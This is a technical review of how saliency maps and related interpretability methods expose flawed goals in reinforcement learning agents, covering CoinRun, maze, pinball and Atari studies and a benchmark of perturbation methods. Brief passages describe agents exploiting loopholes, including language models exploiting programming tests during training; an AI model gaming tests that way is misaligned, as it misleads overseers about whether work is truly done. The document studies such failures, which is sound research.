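Langosco and colleagues trained agents with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, whose value estimates guide the actor's training. To see what the critic responded to, they compared its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

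They then drew saliency maps from the gradient of the value estimate. On both training and test levels, the maps strongly highlighted the end wall but only occasionally highlighted the coin, enemies and buzzsaws. The researchers ignored whether an influence was positive or negative because the signs often made little sense. They concluded that the wall seemed more important than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

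Even a perfect saliency map of the critic would have given the wrong idea of what the actor does. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall the player could walk through. The critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor that followed it should have stopped there. Instead, the actor went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. It had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

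jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, connected this work to the earlier study. They put the agent published by Hilton and colleagues into levels with a moved coin, and it too ignored the coin and ran to the end. Yet on ordinary levels, that agent's saliency maps had marked the coin as good news. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to the altered levels, the coin generally no longer received any positive attribution. They also found no feature that detected coins regardless of the surroundings. Several features responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground.

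Hilton pointed out several problems with this comparison. The altered levels came from a newer version of the game without the speed display, so they were less familiar to the agent than jbkjr and Langosco had realised. They had also recalculated the features on the altered levels, so the method might have missed the original coin feature even if it still had a small influence there. If its influence had fallen, the early layers could have stopped detecting the coin, or the later layers could have stopped using that information. Hilton suggested measuring the attribution of the original features on the new levels, which would have separated some of these possibilities. He agreed, however, that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level rather than the coin.

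### Whether maps of training levels could have exposed the failure

On training levels, the coin and the end wall always appear together. Hilton and colleagues describe how this affects attribution. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add 2 for the wall and nothing for the coin. These networks would give identical value estimates on every training level, but a faithful map could show which one ignores the coin. In the same way, it could distinguish the toy Pong agents that relied on the ball from those that relied on the opponent.

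It does make a map easy to misread, though. Suppose the coin counts only when it is beside a wall, so that the network adds $2cw$ to the value estimate, where $c$ and $w$ are 1 if the coin and the wall are visible and 0 otherwise. Integrated gradients then give each of them a credit of

$$\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha=1.$$

The map correctly marks the coin as valuable on every training level. When the coin is in the middle of a level, $w=0$ and the coin is worth nothing to the agent. The agent that jbkjr and Langosco tested may work this way, and the background shape it mistook for a coin was also next to a wall. But nobody has tested this explanation.

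A saliency map of the policy could show every hazard the agent avoids but miss a general tendency to move right. Integrated gradients explain how an output differs from its value when all the layer's activations are zero. If the network already favours moving right at that baseline, the method won't attribute that preference to any object in the image. Blurring or covering objects has the same limitation, because it can reveal only the influence of what the experimenter changes.

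The gradient maps by Langosco and colleagues did contain a warning, because they emphasised the end wall on training levels too. But a good agent might also use the wall to tell that it is near the coin, and the wall covers more of the image than the coin does. Maps from agents trained on randomly placed coins would have been a useful comparison. Langosco and colleagues trained such agents but don't report saliency maps for them.

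Removing the coin was more informative than looking for it on a heatmap. If the agent had treated the coin and the wall as interchangeable signals, erasing the coin at the end of a level would have changed little, because the wall would have remained. A visible coin earlier in the level should then have raised the value estimate, but Langosco and colleagues found that it did not. Comparing the action probabilities in the same way would have tested the actor as well. Hilton and colleagues could also have removed their coin feature and run the agent on ordinary levels. If the agent had still completed nearly all of them, they would have had a good reason to move the coin.

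Maps of training levels did reveal a different flaw. When Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on only 100 levels, its features focused on irrelevant background objects, and its value estimate rose smoothly as if it had memorised how long each level took. Two such agents completed over 99.9% of their training levels but only 62% and 64% of new ones. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed over 99% of new levels. Two researchers judged how many of the agents' features were interpretable, and their average was 20% with 100 training levels and 84% with 100,000. They disagreed widely about one of the agents trained on 100 levels, which one judge scored at 52.5% and the other at 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues call these results illustrative, because the judgements were subjective and the judges could partly guess how many levels each agent had seen.

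"Understanding RL Vision" suggests that features become interpretable when the training environment is varied enough at the relevant level of detail. This may explain why the paper's method worked for buzzsaws and enemies, which appeared in many different places. The coin was always at the end, so the network could succeed without representing it separately from its surroundings.

### Agents that detect the goal but don't pursue it

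An agent can have a working internal representation of its intended goal and still go somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a version trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right five-by-five region. In about 5,000 test mazes where this agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it went to the cheese about 71% of the time. A simple statistical model based on three distances, such as the distance from the decision point to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy.

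About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 of 128 channels that tracked the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with activations from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the point of decision in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Setting a single activation to a high value could often draw the agent to the matching part of the maze. Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect, so they had not found everything that tracked it.

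The cheese clearly influences this agent, so a faithful saliency map should often highlight it, but the agent sometimes ignores the cheese and goes to the corner. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, drew saliency maps for a maze agent of the same kind. With the cheese at the bottom left, the map highlighted a broad area in the top right corner and marked the cheese only faintly, which fits the agent's known bias towards that corner. In another maze, the map strongly highlighted the area near the cheese while the agent moved away from it. They suggest that the corner might be an intermediate goal, but when they placed the agent there, its probability of moving left towards the cheese was less than 10%. They examined only a few mazes, and the maps that showed the bias came from mazes with the cheese in an unusual place.

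Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried to use a CoinRun agent's internal state to decide when it should ask a better agent for help. The agent could ask when its action probabilities were uncertain or when its internal features looked unusual. Using uncertainty, it asked mostly at the end wall, after it had already missed the coin. Using unusual features, it asked throughout the level, but its requests were unrelated to the coin, and asking at random worked about as well.

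To find out why, they trained two policies on the altered levels to decide when the agent should get help. One received the game image and requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's features from its second-to-last layer. It requested help 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, usually near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. That conclusion is too strong, because the features may have contained information about the coin that the second policy did well enough without using. Training a simple classifier to detect the coin from the features would have been a more direct test. The agent might also detect the coin in an early layer and discard the information later.

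### Recent attempts to detect wrong goals

The clearest recent example of detecting a wrong goal by inspecting an agent uses a readable policy instead of a saliency map. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision-tree agent in a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had learned a solution specific to that layout, and tests with the goal and lava in other places confirmed this. After training on varied layouts, the agent could solve them. The flaw was visible in the tree before these tests, but the environment is designed to produce such failures, so the researchers knew what to look for.

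*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used Grad-CAM and relevance propagation to compare five kinds of CoinRun agent, and found that DQN had diffuse attention and lower performance. But focused attention is not evidence that an agent has learned the right goal, because an agent that runs to the end wall could have focused attention too.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied language model agents using altered tasks and probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's activations. The probes tested whether an agent's activations contained information about its surroundings and planned moves, so the researchers could check whether its actions made sense given what it represented. This could help distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that has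 misread its situation. But a probe shows only that information is present, and the maze agent shows that an agent can represent a goal without pursuing it.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports an early warning sign for a related failure in language models. The researchers trained them on programming tasks with tests that the models could exploit without solving the task. They probed how well the models could judge whether an answer was correct, predict whether the tests would accept it, and reason about the gap between the two. Scores from these probes predicted when exploitation would take hold and how severe it would become, even while it was still rare. Exploitation earns reward during training, so the researchers can watch it grow and check their forecasts, whereas a CoinRun agent that has learned to run right does nothing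 visibly wrong until someone moves the coin.

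## Heatmaps used to find failures nobody had planted

Experimenters have to suspect that a coin or an opponent's paddle matters before they think to test it by moving the coin or stopping the paddle. Atrey and colleagues, who called saliency maps exploratory, would use the maps to form such suspicions, and several groups have done this with agents that had no planted flaw. Because nobody knows in advance what the flaw is in these cases, the strength of each finding depends heavily on what the researchers checked afterwards. It also matters whether they saw signs of the flaw in the map before anyone saw the agent misbehave, and whether watching the agent would have been enough to find it.

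The best-known case is an agent that plays Video Pinball on the Atari. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) trained the agent with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each possible move and picks the move with the highest value. They explained its choices with layer-wise relevance propagation.

### How relevance propagation scores a pixel

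For this agent, the score passed back to the pixels is the action value of the chosen move. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}q_{i'j}}\,R_j .$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in the upper layer, and $q_{ij}$ measures how much neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed to neuron $j$.

For most layers, Lapuschkin and colleagues set $q_{ij}$ to the input times its weight, or to zero if that product is negative, so only inputs that raise a neuron's activation receive any of its relevance. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 10 and three inputs, which contribute 3, 2 and −2 to its activation. The inputs receive 6, 4 and 0. The third gets nothing, although removing it would have made the neuron more active.

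The lowest layer needs a different rule, because a black pixel has the value zero and would otherwise receive no relevance. The researchers divided relevance there in proportion to the squared weights. A filter with weights of 3 and 1 then passes 90% of its relevance to the first pixel and 10% to the second, whatever the pixels contain. Black areas can therefore be highlighted, but this shows only that a filter covering the area mattered. The first filters in these networks cover patches of 8 by 8 pixels in a frame of 84 by 84.

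Because the map starts from the action value, it mostly shows why the predicted score is high, which may not be why the agent chose that move. Lapuschkin and colleagues note that a trained network usually gives similar values to all its possible moves. If moving left is worth 5.1 and moving right 5.0, the map divides up the whole 5.1, not the 0.1 difference that decided the move.

### The pinball agent that ignored its flippers

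The pinball agent scored better than humans. After long training, its heatmaps concentrated on a few high-scoring switches and no longer marked the flippers, which human players use to keep the ball in play. When the researchers inspected the games, they saw that the agent steered the ball entirely by nudging the table.

The agent first guided the ball through a pipe at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball. During this phase, the heatmap also marked the icons at the bottom of the screen that count the passes. After the fourth pass, the heatmap stopped marking the icons and marked a pipe at the top left, where the agent bounced the ball back and forth for points. The agent's nudges never made the game declare a tilt, which ends the ball, although a few strong shoves would have tilted a real pinball machine.

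The agent relied on the ball, the switches and the icons, which do matter for the score. Nudging is a loophole in the game, not a spurious cue, so this case differs from the Pong agents that follow their opponent's paddle. The bright areas on the heatmap would look reasonable for a good player, and the only suspicious sign was that the flippers were not among them.

It isn't clear whether the researchers saw the heatmap before they noticed the nudging. The paper's main text gives that order, but the appendix describes the nudging as a surprising behaviour that they then analysed more closely with heatmaps. They argue that an observer would need to watch many more games to notice that the agent ignores the flippers. But the agent picks every move from a short list of commands, so simply counting the commands it chose should have shown how rarely it used the flippers.

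The stronger claim drawn from the heatmap is that the agent doesn't even keep track of the flippers. Hiding the flippers and checking whether the agent played as well as before would have tested this, but the paper reports no such test. The propagation rule drops negative contributions, so low relevance doesn't prove that the flippers had no influence.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested an image classifier more thoroughly in the same paper. Its heatmaps for pictures of horses highlighted a source tag in the corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in a widely used dataset. The classifier stopped recognising the horse when they removed the tag, and changed its answer from "car" to "horse" when they added the tag to a picture of a car. They could have run a similar check on the pinball agent by lowering the tilt threshold and seeing whether its score collapsed.

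The paper also reports a flaw that people missed when they looked through heatmaps by hand. A second classifier recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain strips that the researchers had added to make the pictures square. The researchers found this only after a program grouped similar heatmaps, and they confirmed it by filling the strips in other ways. They also applied the program to a 95-second recording of the pinball agent, where it separated the top-right phase from the top-left one, which they already knew about.

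One failure in the paper clearly came to light through the agent's behaviour. When the Breakout agent lost a ball late in the game with its paddle partly off the right edge of the screen, it kept choosing to move right. The paddle couldn't move any further, so the picture stayed the same, and the agent repeated its choice and never launched a new ball. Anyone watching could see that the game had stopped. Normally, 10% of the agent's moves were random, which would eventually free it. The heatmaps also showed that relevance on the paddle had almost vanished by the time the agent got stuck.

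### Following saliency through training

Lapuschkin and colleagues also used heatmaps to study how Breakout agents develop. They trained six networks and saved each one 200 times during training. Then they gave all the saved versions the same recorded frames and measured the relative relevance of the ball, the paddle and the tunnel:

$$r=\frac{\text{relevance on object}}{\text{relevance in frame}}\cdot\frac{\text{area of frame}}{\text{area of object}} .$$

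A value of 1 means the object's pixels are about as relevant as the average pixel. The ball became relevant first, before the networks could play even moderately well, and the paddle followed a few saved versions later. The tunnel's relevance began to grow about a fifth of the way through training, when the agents started digging tunnels at the sides of the wall. In a smaller network, the ball and paddle soon became relevant but the tunnel never did, and that network returned only three balls out of four.

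The researchers treat the tunnel result as evidence of strategy, but gradient maps of the same six networks showed no response to the tunnel. A tunnel consists of black pixels, which can receive relevance only because of the squared-weight rule, and some of that relevance may belong to neighbouring bricks. The agent might also value a frame with a tunnel highly without aiming at the tunnel. Moving the tunnel, as Atrey and colleagues did with another agent, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

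Beylier and colleagues turned this kind of measurement into a general method. They first choose the objects to track and label the pixels that belong to each. Then they propagate relevance from the output to the network's last hidden layer and keep the neurons that together carry 90% of it. Each of these neurons gets its own map of the input, and the profile combines the maps:

$$h(o)=\frac1{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{k\in S}R_k(x)\sum_{p\in P_o}R_p^{(k)}(x).$$

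Here $X$ is a set of 50 inputs, $S$ is the set of neurons kept, $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$, and $R_p^{(k)}$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ in neuron $k$'s map. $P_o$ is the set of pixels in object $o$. If two neurons have relevances of 0.7 and 0.3, and the ball's pixels account for 0.5 of the relevance in the first map and 0.1 in the second, the ball's share is $0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.1=0.38$. For agents with non-image inputs, an "object" can be an input channel, such as a joint angle.

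Unlike $r$, this profile doesn't correct for size. Suppose the bricks cover 1,000 pixels and receive 50% of the relevance, while the ball covers 10 pixels and receives 10%. The profile scores the bricks five times as high as the ball, but per pixel the ball is 20 times as relevant. Beylier and colleagues found that doubling the size of a ball raised its share of the relevance even in a network that had not yet learned anything. Comparing the same object between agents, or in one agent over time, is therefore safer than comparing different objects.

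The researchers made the first kind of comparison with ten agents from each of four learning algorithms in four Atari games. In Breakout, saliency moved from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and the paddle before the agents' scores improved much. It later returned to the bricks in DQN and QR-DQN agents, whose play collapsed when the researchers recoloured the bricks.

To find out why, they varied the size of the replay buffer, the store of past experience that these two algorithms repeatedly learn from. With larger buffers, the share of saliency on the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks, although the effect was weaker for QR-DQN. This is better evidence than a single saliency map because a change in training shifted both the saliency and the behaviour in the expected direction, but it comes from only three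 agents per setting.

The collapse after recolouring is also a fairly clear case of a map predicting a failure. But the map wasn't essential, because Blüml and colleagues exposed a similar weakness in another Breakout agent just by recolouring the bricks. A map could save much more work in a game with hundreds of objects to alter.

Beylier and colleagues also report less favourable results. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, gave the bricks more weight in PPO and A2C agents than the other methods did, although recolouring the bricks hardly affected those agents. Anyone using SmoothGrad alone might have expected the recolouring to make them fail. In a custom version of Pong, SmoothGrad, plain gradients and perturbation each placed more than 60% of the saliency on the background. The researchers count this in favour of relevance propagation, but a map that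 marks objects more neatly is more plausible without necessarily being more faithful to how the agent decides.

### A worthless ball and a redundant sense

The custom Pong games were designed to show how rewards shape what agents rely on. One version had a single ball, and another added a second ball that earned nothing. In a third, the agent gained a point for hitting the second ball and lost one for missing it. Most of the agents' ball saliency was on the original ball in the first two versions and on the second ball in the third. But in the second version, some saliency was still on the worthless ball.

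The researchers then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. Agents most often played the ball with more saliency, and those trained with the worthless ball sometimes played that one. Beylier and colleagues see this as an unintended strategy. The choice test supported this reading of the saliency map, but counting how often the agents hit the worthless ball would have revealed the same habit.

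The saliency on the worthless ball may also have a better explanation. Both balls start in the middle of the screen and move in the same horizontal direction, but one goes up and the other down. Their positions mirror each other until a paddle hits one of them, so an agent could use the worthless ball to locate the valuable one without trying to hit it.

Beylier and colleagues also swapped the balls' colours and found the same preferences. They conclude that the agents weren't responding to simple visual cues, but the swap changed very little of what the agents saw, because they see the game in greyscale. The usual conversion gives the light grey ball a brightness of 236 out of 255 and the yellow ball about 226.

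The custom game contains another possible shortcut. Its opponent always places its paddle at the height of the first ball, so the paddle is an even better guide to that ball's height than in Atari Pong. During training, saliency on the opponent's paddle rose before saliency on the agent's own. The researchers report no test of this possible shortcut with the opponent hidden or stopped.

In the experiments with a simulated human arm, the profile covered both vision and the felt position and movement of the arm. One task was to park a toy car with a joystick. Saliency on the felt inputs rose while the agent learned to reach the joystick, and saliency on vision rose later, when the reward depended on parking the car. This pattern matches the demands of the task, but the evidence would be more convincing if the researchers had disturbed each sense at both stages.

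In the button-pressing task, saliency on the buttons was higher when the buttons moved during training (p = 0.009, ten agents per group). Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but its p-value was above the researchers' threshold of 0.01. The evidence that the original agents neglected the buttons is therefore weaker than the main result suggests.

Selder, Beylier and colleagues (2026) found another weakness in simulated users of this kind from behaviour alone, without needing a heatmap. In *Visual Bias in Simulated Users*, they trained 247 simulated users to point at or track a target, then changed the brightness of the scene. Agents trained with black objects on a black background performed best under their training conditions and worst after small changes.

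The cause is harder to establish. Selder and colleagues suggest that some agents treat every pixel that isn't black as an object. This would explain why a grey background confuses agents trained on a black one, but not easily how they found a black target on a black background, unless the lighting made parts of the target brighter. A saliency map could show which pixels these agents respond to and help researchers choose what to alter next.

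### When the reward itself is wrong

When nobody can write down the reward for a task, researchers sometimes train a network to predict it from examples, and an agent then learns from this reward model. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used saliency maps to look for spurious features in such models. They trained the models on the true rewards of simple games, which should be easier than learning from people's judgements.

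In one game, an agent walks across a small grid to a goal block at the top left or bottom right, and earns 1 point when it covers the block. A reward model receives the image before a move, $s$, and the image after it, $s'$. To calculate the reward correctly, it must find the goal in $s$ and check whether the agent covers that spot in $s'$. Gradient maps showed that the model responded almost entirely to $s'$.

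The researchers guessed that the model had learned to output 0 when a goal block was visible in $s'$ and 1 when none was. This works in training because the only goal disappears from view when the agent covers it. They tested the guess on handmade images. The model output nearly 1 when there was no goal, nearly 0 when the agent had just covered one of two goals, and a negative number when there were many goals.

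This may be the best case for saliency maps as a way to find flaws. The map led to a precise guess that could easily have been wrong, and the test images confirmed its main idea. The agents' behaviour would not have revealed the flaw, because even in a new game with two goals, agents trained on the faulty model did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward.

They did well because an agent only needs the model to rank outcomes correctly. In the new game, the model gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for everything else, so reaching a goal was still the best option. More generally, for any function $\Phi$ of the state, adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to a reward never changes which policy is best, where $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward. A saliency map can highlight whatever $\Phi$ depends on, even though $\Phi$ doesn't affect what the agent should do.

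Michaud and colleagues describe a game in which the model would fail badly. Touching a certain object would remove every goal block, and the model would reward the agent for touching it. They didn't build this game, so although the map and the test images established a flaw in the model, they didn't show an agent failing because of it.

They also trained reward models for Atari games. Perturbation maps marked the score display in Seaquest and the ball in Breakout. In Seaquest, the displayed score changes at the same moment as the reward, so the model only has to detect that the digits have changed. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to be useful. When the researchers removed the display, the Seaquest model's predictions became much noisier and the Breakout model's stayed the same. The maps had therefore correctly indicated which model would be affected.

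It is less clear that the Seaquest flaw harmed the agents. The table gives the true reward earned by agents trained on either the true reward or the model's predictions.

| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 |

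With the display removed, the Seaquest agents trained on the model earned 24% less. But those trained on the true reward earned 47% less, so the model's reliance on the display can't explain most of the drop. With the display, the agents trained on the model earned 41% as much as those trained on the true reward, and without it they earned 58% as much. Michaud and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be used to predict when a model's output will change but not whether an agent trained on it will fail.

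They warn that their methods may miss problems and give engineers "a false sense of security". They also got poor results from integrated gradients, Guided Grad-CAM and two other saliency methods, but don't say whether those maps were misleading or just hard to read.

A display of this kind did hurt agents in Sonic the Hedgehog, where agents earn reward by moving right. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes saliency maps that highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and other background objects. An agent that could see only the scoreboard still learned to earn a reward of about 5,000 in training. This shows that the scoreboard contains enough information to get through familiar levels, but not that an agent that sees the whole screen depends on it.

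The second, more direct check was to cover the scoreboard during training, which improved performance on new levels by 10% for two different networks. Comparing performance on training and test levels could have shown that the original agents had overfitted, but not that the scoreboard was a cause.

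## Five saliency methods compared on four Atari games

Saliency methods can disagree about the same agent, as SmoothGrad and relevance propagation did about the bricks in Breakout. A researcher who wants to know whether an agent relies on the scoreboard therefore has to decide which method to trust. Huber, Limmer and André (2022) compared five perturbation methods computationally, without human judges, in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They describe this as the first such comparison for deep reinforcement learning agents.

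The researchers trained DQN agents on two games that such agents play very well, Breakout and Space Invaders, and two that they play badly, Frostbite and Ms Pac-Man. Each agent takes the last four frames as input, in greyscale at 84 by 84 pixels, and outputs a value for each possible action. None of the agents had a known failure, so the researchers could not check whether a map revealed one. Instead, they ran two indirect tests, a parameter randomisation check and an insertion metric, on 1,000 states from each game.

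### How the methods make their maps

All five methods change the image, run the agent again and measure how its output changes. Occlusion sensitivity slides a small black or grey square across the image and measures how far the chosen action's value falls. Noise sensitivity, the benchmark's name for the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, uses half the sum of the squared changes in all the action values.

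RISE covers many parts of the image at once. It generates $N$ random masks $M_i$ and multiplies the image $I$ by each of them. The saliency of a pixel $\lambda$ is the average action value $q$ over these masked images, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each:

$$S(\lambda)=\frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}q(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a mask cell leaves the image visible. A pixel scores highly if the agent tends to predict a high reward when that pixel is visible.

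LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels. It blacks out random combinations of them and fits a linear model that predicts the action value from the superpixels left visible. The model's weights become the saliency map. Huber and colleagues used three algorithms to divide the image (Felzenszwalb, Quickshift and SLIC), so LIME appears three times in their results. The fifth method, SARFA, compares the chosen action with its alternatives.

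Every method has settings, such as the size of the square. Researchers often adjust these by hand until the maps look reasonable, which favours plausible maps over faithful ones. Huber and colleagues instead tried 4,918 combinations of settings on ten states and kept the ones that did best on the insertion metric, as long as a map took no more than about three seconds to generate.

This procedure is better, but it uses the same metric to tune and rank the methods. The three-second time limit also affected some methods more than others. Occlusion with one-pixel black squares scored 6.76 in tuning but took about 11 seconds per map, so the comparison used two-pixel squares, which scored 2.33. SARFA's tuning score fell from 7.03 to 1.46 for the same reason. The benchmark therefore compares the methods at settings that fit the time limit, which may not be their best.

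### Randomising the network layer by layer

A saliency map should depend on what the network has learned, and the parameter randomisation check tests whether it does. If a network with random weights produces the same map as the trained one, the map probably shows something about the image, such as where its edges are.

The agents' networks have three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, the last of which outputs the action values. The researchers first drew a saliency map for the trained network. They then replaced the output layer's weights with random ones and drew another map. They went on to randomise the layers below, one after another, until all five were random, drawing a new map at each stage. They measured each new map's similarity to the original in the ranking of its pixels, its local structure and the direction of its edges. They also compared the original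 with a negative of each new map, because two maps that differ only in sign highlight the same places.

Passing this check is a minimum requirement. A program that turned a network's weights into an arbitrary pattern would pass, because any change in the weights would change the pattern. Huber and colleagues use the check to find methods that don't work at all, not to rank the rest.

Most of the methods clearly depended on the learned weights. LIME's maps kept similar edges after the weights were randomised, but this is probably weak evidence about their faithfulness. LIME divides a given image into the same superpixels whatever the weights are, so the borders between them don't move. LIME did well on the other two measures.

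Noise sensitivity had a more serious problem. Its maps changed little when the researchers randomised the output layer, which turns the features the network has detected into a value for each action. A map that hardly depends on this layer is poor evidence of why the agent chose one action over another.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the last hidden layer has one neuron for the ball and one for the paddle, and blurring either object lowers its neuron by 3. The value of LEFT is the ball neuron minus the paddle neuron, and the value of RIGHT is their sum. Blurring the ball lowers both values by 3. Blurring the paddle raises LEFT by 3 and lowers RIGHT by 3. Noise sensitivity gives both objects the same score:

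$$\tfrac12(3^2+3^2)=9.$$

If the output layer were changed so that LEFT's value is the sum and RIGHT's is the difference, the agent would value its moves quite differently, but the ball and the paddle would still score 9 each. In a map of how far LEFT's value falls, the ball would stay at 3 and the paddle would change from −3 to 3.

To find the cause, Huber and colleagues tested two modified versions of noise sensitivity. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. Replacing the scoring formula with the one from occlusion sensitivity, which considers only the chosen action, made the maps depend much more on the output layer. They conclude that the original formula fails because it considers all the actions and so measures the overall change in the output.

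This is probably part of the explanation, but the new formula also leaves out the squaring, so it distinguishes a rise in value from a fall. In the toy example, squaring matters just as much as including both actions, because half the squared change in LEFT alone would be 4.5 for both objects, before and after the output layer changed. The benchmark has no version that scores only the chosen action but keeps the square, so it can't separate the effect of removing the square from the effect of leaving out the other actions.

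The result counts against the blurring maps that researchers have used to explain Atari agents. Such a map can still show what the lower layers have learned to detect, which may be why the maps in the hidden-hint experiment differed between the overfit and control agents. Those agents also had separate outputs for the policy and the state value. A DQN agent's action values all rise and fall with the state value, and noise sensitivity picks up these shared changes. The problem may therefore be milder for agents with separate outputs, which the method was originally designed for.

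### Uncovering the most salient pixels first

The insertion metric starts with a fully covered image. It uncovers the 84 most salient pixels (about 1.2% of the image), runs the agent and records its output for the action that the map explains. Then it uncovers the next 84, and so on until the whole image is visible. If the map highlights the pixels that matter, the output should return quickly, and the area under the curve should be large.

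Suppose that an image has four equal parts and that the agent's output is 0 when they are all covered and 1 when they are all visible. One map ranks the ball first, and the output goes through 0, 0.6, 0.9, 1 and 1 as the parts appear. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of

$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac{0+0.6}{2}+\tfrac{0.6+0.9}{2}+\tfrac{0.9+1}{2}+\tfrac{1+1}{2}\right)=0.75.$$

Another map ranks empty background first, and the output goes through 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Its area is only 0.25.

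A deletion metric instead covers the most salient pixels first. If the map is good, the output falls quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Huber and colleagues left this metric out because it is so similar to how perturbation methods make their maps.

The researchers covered the image with either black or random pixel values. Black resembles the background in most Atari games, so covering an object with it more or less deletes the object. They included random values because earlier work on image classifiers had shown that the choice of fill can have a large effect on such metrics.

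They also had to decide which output to measure. As with the pinball agent, most of an action value may come from the situation and very little from the choice of move. To isolate the choice, Huber and colleagues subtract the average over all the actions $\mathcal A$, which gives an estimate of the action's advantage:

$$A(I,a)=q(I,a)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a'\in\mathcal A}q(I,a').$$

Suppose three actions have values of 49, 50 and 51, and the chosen action has an advantage of 1. If covering the scoreboard lowered all three values by 40, the chosen action's value would fall from 51 to 11, but its advantage would still be 1. The researchers use the action value to test whether a map explains the agent's estimate of the state value, and the advantage to test whether the map explains the choice of action.

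### Scores that depend on the fill

The benchmark has four versions of the insertion metric for each game, one for each combination of two outputs and two fills. The table shows the average scores for Ms Pac-Man. The random maps assign saliency to pixels by chance and serve as a baseline.

| Method | Action value, black fill | Action value, random fill | Advantage, black fill | Advantage, random fill |
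|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random maps | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |
| Occlusion, black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| Noise sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred circles | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| LIME with SLIC | 2.47 | 0.62 | 0.67 | −0.36 |

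Changing occlusion's squares from black to grey reverses its results on the same agent and states. With black squares, occlusion has the best score for the action value when the metric also uses black, but does worse than random maps when the metric uses random pixels. With grey squares, it does worse than random maps when the metric uses black, and best when the metric uses random pixels.

A likely reason is that grey occlusion marks not only objects but also empty areas of the maze where a new object would matter. A grey square over an empty area looks like an object, whereas a black square there changes almost nothing, so black occlusion marks only objects. When the metric covers the image with random pixels, uncovering an empty area removes a lot of false detail, which gives maps that include such areas an advantage.

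In some cases, none of the original methods did better than random maps. For the advantage with random fill, random maps scored 0.40 in Frostbite and 0.89 in Space Invaders, while the best real maps scored 0.38 and 0.87. Grey occlusion and blurred SARFA later did somewhat better in both games, but their lead in Space Invaders was small compared with the variation between states. In that game, grey occlusion scored 1.04 with a standard deviation of 3.5.

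Each of the original methods was compared with the random maps 16 times, once for each combination of four games and four versions of the metric. RISE had a higher average than the random maps in 14 of these comparisons, noise sensitivity in 11, black occlusion in 10 and SARFA with black circles in only 8. RISE was the closest to a good all-round method, although on any given version of the metric it scored well below the other methods that suited that version. Breakout was an exception to most of these patterns. LIME did best there on most versions, but Breakout's scores also varied the most between states.

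Some of the highest scores are suspicious. The researchers divided each action value by the agent's value for the uncovered image, so every action-value curve ends at 1. If the full width of the curve also counts as 1, which seems likely from the size of the scores, the area under a curve that rises steadily from 0 to 1 can't exceed 1. But black occlusion scored 3.08 in Ms Pac-Man and 5.65 in Frostbite, so the agents must have predicted several times as much reward from partly covered images as from the real ones.

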